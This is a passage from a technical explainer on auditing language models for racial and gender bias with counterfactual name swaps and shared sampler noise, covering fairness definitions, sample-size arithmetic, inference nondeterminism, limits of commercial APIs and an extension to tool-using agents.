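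The main experiment was much larger, with 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, legal or salary advice. Tonneau and colleagues signalled race and gender through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation with a real user. For race, they also rewrote prompts in African American English. These signals often led to different conclusions, so they were not interchangeable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal of race clearly favoured Black users while another clearly favoured White users. The same was true of gender. An audit with a single signal would have reached a different conclusion from the direction most signals agreed on 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

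Replies to Black and White users were also far more alike when race was signalled in the same way (a correlation of about 0.98) than replies to users of the same race when it was signalled in different ways (about 0.66). The test never detected OLMo 2 7B inferring that someone writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect shifted its answers more than those of any other model.

If swapping the name on an application changes the reply, an auditor can safely claim that the model treats applications with these names differently. It is risky to claim that the model treats Black applicants differently, because names can also suggest age, education and circumstances. To support that broader claim, the auditor can check whether several signals of race give similar results, and whether the gap persists when the application states those other details.

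Spelling things out also helps when a swap would change what the model assumes about details the prompt omits. If a note describes a 30-year-old with abdominal pain and the auditor changes "man" to "woman", pregnancy becomes a possible cause, and recommending an extra test would be medically sound. Crabtree and colleagues discuss this as a failure of *information equivalence*, in which telling a reader about one attribute changes what the reader believes about others. Adding that a pregnancy test was negative would make the two notes more comparable.

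### Whether race and sex can be causes

Some researchers also object to the claim about race on philosophical grounds. Nobody can change only a person's race, and these researchers doubt that something nobody can change should count as a cause. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, acknowledge the controversy but think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes. In their view, an imagined change of race is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Experiments with names make one of these changes, to what Kusner and colleagues call "race perception".

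The objection is weaker for language models than for people, because a model receives only text and the auditor can change that text. But the auditor must still decide which associated traits count as part of race. Suppose the model rejects Lakisha more often because it associates her name with poverty. One auditor may say that class is the cause and race is incidental. Another may reply that this association is part of how racial bias works, and that the applicant loses the job in either case. Experiments can't settle that dispute, but they can show whether the gap disappears when the application indicates that Lakisha is well off, which someone trying to fix the model needs to know.

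### Fairness to a person

Kusner and colleagues also gave the best-known definition of fairness in terms of counterfactuals. It resembles counterfactual token generation closely enough to cause confusion, since both hold some background variables fixed, change an attribute and compute the result. The definition says that a predictor *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute *a* and other observed features *x*, and for every possible outcome *y* and alternative attribute *a′*,

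*P(Ŷ with A set to a is y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ is y | x, a)*

The probabilities come from uncertainty about *U*, here the person's unobserved background. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with records of 21,790 law students. They assume that a student's race, sex and unobserved level of knowledge together influence their college grades and entrance exam score. The method estimates the student's knowledge from the scores, race and sex in the record, then changes the race and works out the scores this student would have had with the same knowledge. A fair predictor gives the same forecast before and after this change.

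Swapping a name without changing the scores can reverse an audit's verdict on fairness. For example, an exam might understate one group's ability by 10 points. A student from that group with an ability of 60 would score 50, and a school would add 10 points to forecast 60. If an auditor changes the student's group but keeps the score at 50, the forecast drops to 50 and the auditor reports bias. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, however, the school's method is fair, because the student would have scored 60 as a member of the other group and the school would still have forecast 60, without adding any points.

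An auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake of inferring fairness from an unchanged result. In another of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Changing only the race on the application doesn't change the price, so the insurer passes the swap test, but it still fails the definition because the same driver might have owned a car of another colour if they had belonged to another group.

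The noise in counterfactual token generation is a list of random numbers that the software draws while processing an application, and another run would draw different ones. These numbers don't describe anyone's knowledge, driving or upbringing. Holding them fixed means that Emily's and Lakisha's applications are processed with the same random numbers, whereas Kusner and colleagues hold fixed the characteristics that a person brings to the situation. A model can therefore give identical replies under shared noise and still penalise people for the effects of past discrimination on their grades, address or employment history.

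Both approaches rest on equations that data can't fully test. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not single one out. The approaches differ greatly in practice, though, because someone with access to a sampler can read its code, while nobody can look up the equations that connect a student's race to an exam score.

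They defend the extra assumptions by arguing that equal averages are not enough, since a system could discriminate strongly against half the members of a group and in favour of the other half and still produce equal averages. This is a good reason to look at each application separately, but a weaker reason to care about each individual *draw*. If the model rejects an applicant with 34% probability as Lakisha and 30% as Emily, the name has raised her risk whatever the random numbers are. Under a stable sampler, the noise only determines which 4% of such applicants lose a job they would otherwise have got. It would be strange to say that the model was unfair only to those applicants when the others faced the same extra risk.

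### Similar treatment without shared noise

A more recent definition does without the paired draws altogether. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, start from the definition of Kusner and colleagues and adapt it to open-ended text. They write two prompts, *x* and *x′*, that differ only in a demographic detail, and require that

*p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)*

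for every kind of behaviour *h*. Here *H* extracts what matters from a reply *Y*: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The replies may use different names and pronouns or phrase the same advice differently. What has to match is how often each kind of advice appears.

Independent runs are enough to test this definition. A model that rejects both Emily and Lakisha 30% of the time passes, even though one independent run per name would give different decisions 42% of the time. If the rates were 30% and 34%, whether the model passes would depend on how much difference the "≈" allows. The definition doesn't set that limit, and setting it requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

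Applying the definition to long replies is harder, because nobody has a general formula for *H*. Demir and colleagues instead use a reward model, a program that scores the quality of replies, and compare average scores. But their reward model gave the same reply a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. They therefore rewrite each reply to fit the other prompt, changing "he" to "she", for example, and compare both sets of replies under the same prompt. An auditor who uses one model to grade another's answers could run into the same bias. Equal average scores are also a weaker condition than the definition, since a model could give men and women different advice of equal quality.

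Demir and colleagues require similar behaviour only where the demographic detail is irrelevant to a correct answer. They sorted about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether it was relevant, following a policy they had developed with subject experts. For abdominal pain, treating the two patients identically could be a mistake. *What's in a Name?* (2024) gives a less comfortable hypothetical example, in which a model offers members of racial minorities more cautious investment advice. If they have less wealth on average, they might do better financially with that model than with one that ignores the correlation. An auditor could measure the difference in advice precisely and still not know whether to call it unfair, because that depends on whether it is acceptable to guess a client's wealth from their race and whether the model could have asked.

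## What does an auditor need in order to run such a test?

An auditor must be able to save and reuse the sampler's random numbers, and needs software that computes the same probabilities every time it receives the same text. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can meet both requirements with the right settings. The strongest commercial models give outsiders much less control.

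### The protocol

For an open-weight model that screens the applications of Emily and Lakisha, the test has seven steps:

1. Decide what the outcome is, how to read it from a reply, and which comparison will answer the question.
2. Write both versions of each application, and a third version with a harmless edit.
3. Choose a new seed for each application and each repetition. Generate the reply to the original version and save the generator's state at every output position, along with the model version, software, temperature and filters.
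4. Rerun the unchanged prompt from the saved states and check that the reply is identical.
5. Swap the name and generate the counterfactual reply from the same states. Do the same for the harmless edit.
6. Repeat with new seeds and more applications.
7. Calculate one difference per pair, average the differences within each application, then analyse those averages across applications.

Step 1 should include a rule for replies that contain no clear decision. In the study by Ali, only 1.3% of 48,000 multiple-choice replies had no readable answer, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions, so dropping every affected question would have removed 43% of the test. In a hiring audit, dropping such replies could also hide bias, because the model might decline to assess Lakisha more often than Emily, so it is safer to count refusals as a separate outcome.

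Step 7 matters because repeated draws from one application provide less information than draws from many. Suppose the name makes no difference in half of all applications and raises the rejection rate by 8 points in the other half, for an average gap of 4 points. With *N* randomly chosen applications and *R* draws for each, the variance of the estimated gap is

*B/N + W/(NR)*

*B* is the variance of the gap across applications, here 0.0016. *W* is the average variance across draws for the same application, which is 0.0368 for a one-token decision with shared noise and a stable sampler. The table shows three ways to collect 1,000 pairs.

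| Applications | Draws per application | Standard error of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.014 |

Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.006 in every row, which is less than half the true figure when there are only ten applications. Adding applications is therefore the better way to improve an estimate of the average, while adding draws per application helps identify which applications the name affects.

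### New noise for every pair

The auditor needs to use the same noise for both replies in a pair and fresh noise for each new pair. If the auditor used one seed for all 1,000 applications, and the model rejected every Emily with probability 30% and every Lakisha with probability 34%, the same random numbers would decide every case. The auditor would have a 96% chance of finding no difference in any pair, and a 4% chance of finding that the model rejected Lakisha and accepted Emily in all 1,000. Rejection rates vary across real applications, which makes the problem less extreme but doesn't remove it.

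In the experiment by Ali, a shared seed affected not only which letters the model chose but also which questions it got right together. Ali's test looks for groups of questions that a model tends to get right, or wrong, in the same passes through the question set. It uses the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the questions, a number that grows when a group of questions moves together. If the answers are independent, this number should stay below about

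*(1 + √(questions/passes))²*

When Qwen2.5-7B used one seed for all the questions in a pass, 41 questions had answers that varied enough to analyse. With 100 passes, the largest eigenvalue was 10.00, above the limit of 2.69. When every answer had its own seed, the same model's largest eigenvalue was 2.56, below a limit of 2.74. None of the twelve runs with separate seeds exceeded its limit. The test isn't sensitive to small groups, though. In simulations it detected a group of nine related questions at most a quarter of the time.

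The problem didn't show up in the model's total score. Noise that favoured "B" raised the score on questions where B was correct and lowered it on the others, so the effects cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel in a hiring audit, because "reject" means the same thing on every application.

Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. Ali gave Llama-3-8B five example questions with answers and changed them between passes. The model tended to copy the letters of the example answers, so its answers within a pass were again correlated. An auditor who includes examples should use the same ones for both versions of an application and draw new ones for the next application.

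### Why the same seed can give different text

Besides saving the noise, an auditor needs the model to produce the same probabilities for the same input on every run. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In an example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can change the probabilities slightly.

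A server can give the same prompt slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times, because it handles requests from many users in batches and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. Another common explanation is that the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that this isn't the main cause, because the routines that run a language model normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given workload.

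Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, these routines increased the time to generate 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

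Under Gumbel-max, a rounding error changes the token only if the two largest sums are almost equal. This is rare for any one token but more likely to happen somewhere in a long reply. If rounding moved 0.01% of the probability at each step, it would change between 0.01% and 0.02% of tokens, which would alter roughly 10 to 18% of 1,000-token replies.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, besides batch size, changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also change a model's replies. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

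Both vLLM and SGLang now have settings for deterministic generation. Ali used vLLM's setting to compare 24 models, always picking the most likely token, and then collected all 48,000 answers a second time. Six of the chosen options differed between the two runs. Ali notes that the output still varies slightly each time the software starts, so it is sensible to generate both replies in a pair without restarting it.

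The check with an unchanged prompt needs to run under the same conditions as the audit. A reply that reproduces exactly on an idle machine may change when the machine is processing hundreds of applications at once. If exact reproduction is impossible, the auditor should report how often the decision changes when the unchanged prompt is rerun, as a baseline for the flip rate.

An auditor who makes a swap inside the reply needs to do a further check. The model wrote the original reply one token at a time, but in the rerun it reads the first part of that reply all at once, as input. Thinking Machines explains that software may add numbers in a different order in the two cases. The auditor can test for this by feeding the first half of an unchanged reply back to the model and checking that the second half comes out the same.

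### What commercial models allow

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023. Its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), since archived, describes the results as mostly consistent. In its 2026 reference page, *Create chat completion*, OpenAI still lists the seed as a beta feature and promises only a "best effort" at repeating a reply. Each reply can come with a fingerprint that identifies the server's configuration, so an auditor can at least discard a pair if the configuration changed between the two replies.

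OpenAI may also drop the seed. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface has no such setting. OpenAI recommends that interface for new projects. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, doesn't guarantee repeatable replies either, and warns that replies are generally less repeatable when the request allows longer ones.

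Auditors also have less access to temperature and token probabilities than they used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for both, along with top-p, unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so an auditor may still be able to read probabilities from those three models.

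Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and says that reasoning is always on. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that Amazon's service accepts for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply, so an auditor cannot change a word partway through a reply and ask the model to continue, even with fresh noise.

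In principle, an auditor who has the token probabilities can do the sampling on another computer by adding Gumbel noise to the probabilities, picking the next token, sending the longer text back to the model and repeating. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that pairing replies from proprietary models requires only the next-token probabilities, and suggest that providers could do the pairing internally or share the probabilities with evaluation platforms. This is much less practical for outsiders. OpenAI's chat interface returns probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position, so sampling from them amounts to top-k sampling, which loses the guarantee of counterfactual stability. The service must also allow the auditor to submit a half-written reply for the model to continue.

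| Access | What the auditor can do |
| --- | --- |
| Open weights and control of the sampler | Replay the original noise, or use hindsight sampling if only the text survives |
| Hosted model with a working seed | Pair replies on the seed, under whatever sampler the provider uses |
| Hosted model with token probabilities | Read the probability of a one-token decision directly |
| Hosted model that returns only text | Sample each version many times, or carry over the category of a reply |

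Outsiders who test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 should expect the situation in the last row of the table. Even a reliable seed might not help much with these models, because they reason before answering.

If a service does accept a seed, the auditor should test it before relying on it by sending one prompt many times with the same seed and many times with different seeds. If the same-seed replies are no more alike than the different-seed replies, the seed has no useful effect.

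### Agents that use tools

A hiring agent does more than write text. It might look up an applicant's record, email a referee, read the answer and then decide. Saving the sampler's noise doesn't control how the referee responds. If the referee answers in Emily's run but not in Lakisha's, the decisions may differ for a reason unrelated to how the model treats the two names.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, extended counterfactual token generation to this situation. In their example, a network operator asks an agent in ordinary language to configure a 5G base station. The agent writes the configuration, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent summarises them in a report. The operator then wants to know what the report would have been after a different request. Three equations describe the process:

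- *A = f_A(X, U_A)*: the agent turns the request *X* into actions *A*.
- *Z = f_Z(A, U_Z)*: the environment responds to the actions with results *Z*.
- *Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y)*: the agent writes the report *Y*.

*U_A* and *U_Y* are the agent's Gumbel noise, which the software can save. *U_Z* covers chance events in the network, such as changes in signal strength, and nobody has a record of it. To estimate it, Farzaneh and colleagues run a simulator many times with known noise and train a neural network to infer the noise from the actions and results. The neural network then estimates likely values of *U_Z* for a real episode. The agent handles the new request with its original noise, the simulator uses the estimated noise to respond, and the agent writes a new report.

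In the test, the "real" network was a detailed simulation, so the researchers could rerun it with the same seed to get the true answer. The method had only a simplified simulator, which left out rapid signal changes and some of the variation in queues. The agent was Llama 3 8B-Instruct, and the changed requests altered details such as the number of users or the rule for sharing capacity. The table compares the predicted measurements with the true ones in 100 test cases. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

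| Method | Average error, speed | Average error, delay | Correlation, speed | Correlation, delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified simulator with estimated noise | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| New run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| New run on the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The simplified simulator with estimated noise predicted that particular episode better than a new run on the "real" network did, so information about what had happened at the time helped more than a realistic environment. GPT-4, acting as a judge, chose this method's report as the closest to the true one in 92% of cases and the new run's report in the other 8%. The measurements are better evidence than GPT-4's choices, because reports that reuse the agent's noise may resemble the true report partly in their wording.

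The results depend on how realistic the simulator is. Farzaneh and colleagues tested four levels of realism and found that errors shrank as realism increased, with the largest reductions at the lower levels. Some error remained even when the simulator behaved exactly like the "real" network, because the noise still had to be estimated.

Different estimates of the noise can lead to different reports, so the researchers also developed a way to return a set of plausible ones. The program adds a report to the set if its quality score is high enough and it isn't too similar to the reports already there. It stops when one report scores well enough. To choose the three thresholds, the researchers counted how often the set contained no acceptable report in 150 cases with known answers.

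For example, the researchers might tolerate a miss rate of 30%. A procedure with a true miss rate of 30% would miss about 45 of the 150 cases on average, and the chance of it missing 30 or fewer would be less than 1%. A count of 30 misses is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below the limit, although the researchers need a stricter standard when they try many thresholds. In their tests, the miss rate stayed close to the chosen limit. The guarantee applies to the average over similar cases, so an auditor can infer little from it about any one applicant. It also requires a set of cases with known counterfactual answers, which an auditor can't get from an environment that nobody can rerun.

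None of these experiments changed a person's sex or race. A referee is also much harder to simulate than a radio signal. If the auditor used a second language model to play the referee, that model might react to the name too, and the auditor could mistake its bias for the agent's.

The auditor often doesn't need to simulate anything. If the agent makes the same request in both runs, such as looking up the same application number, the auditor can return the recorded answer. If the request changes, the auditor can run it on a test copy of the database. Changing only the name in the referee's email isolates the agent's own reaction to the name, but leaves out any effect the name would have had on the referee. As with long reasoning, the final decision should have its own seed, so that an extra lookup in one run doesn't change the random numbers used for the decision.
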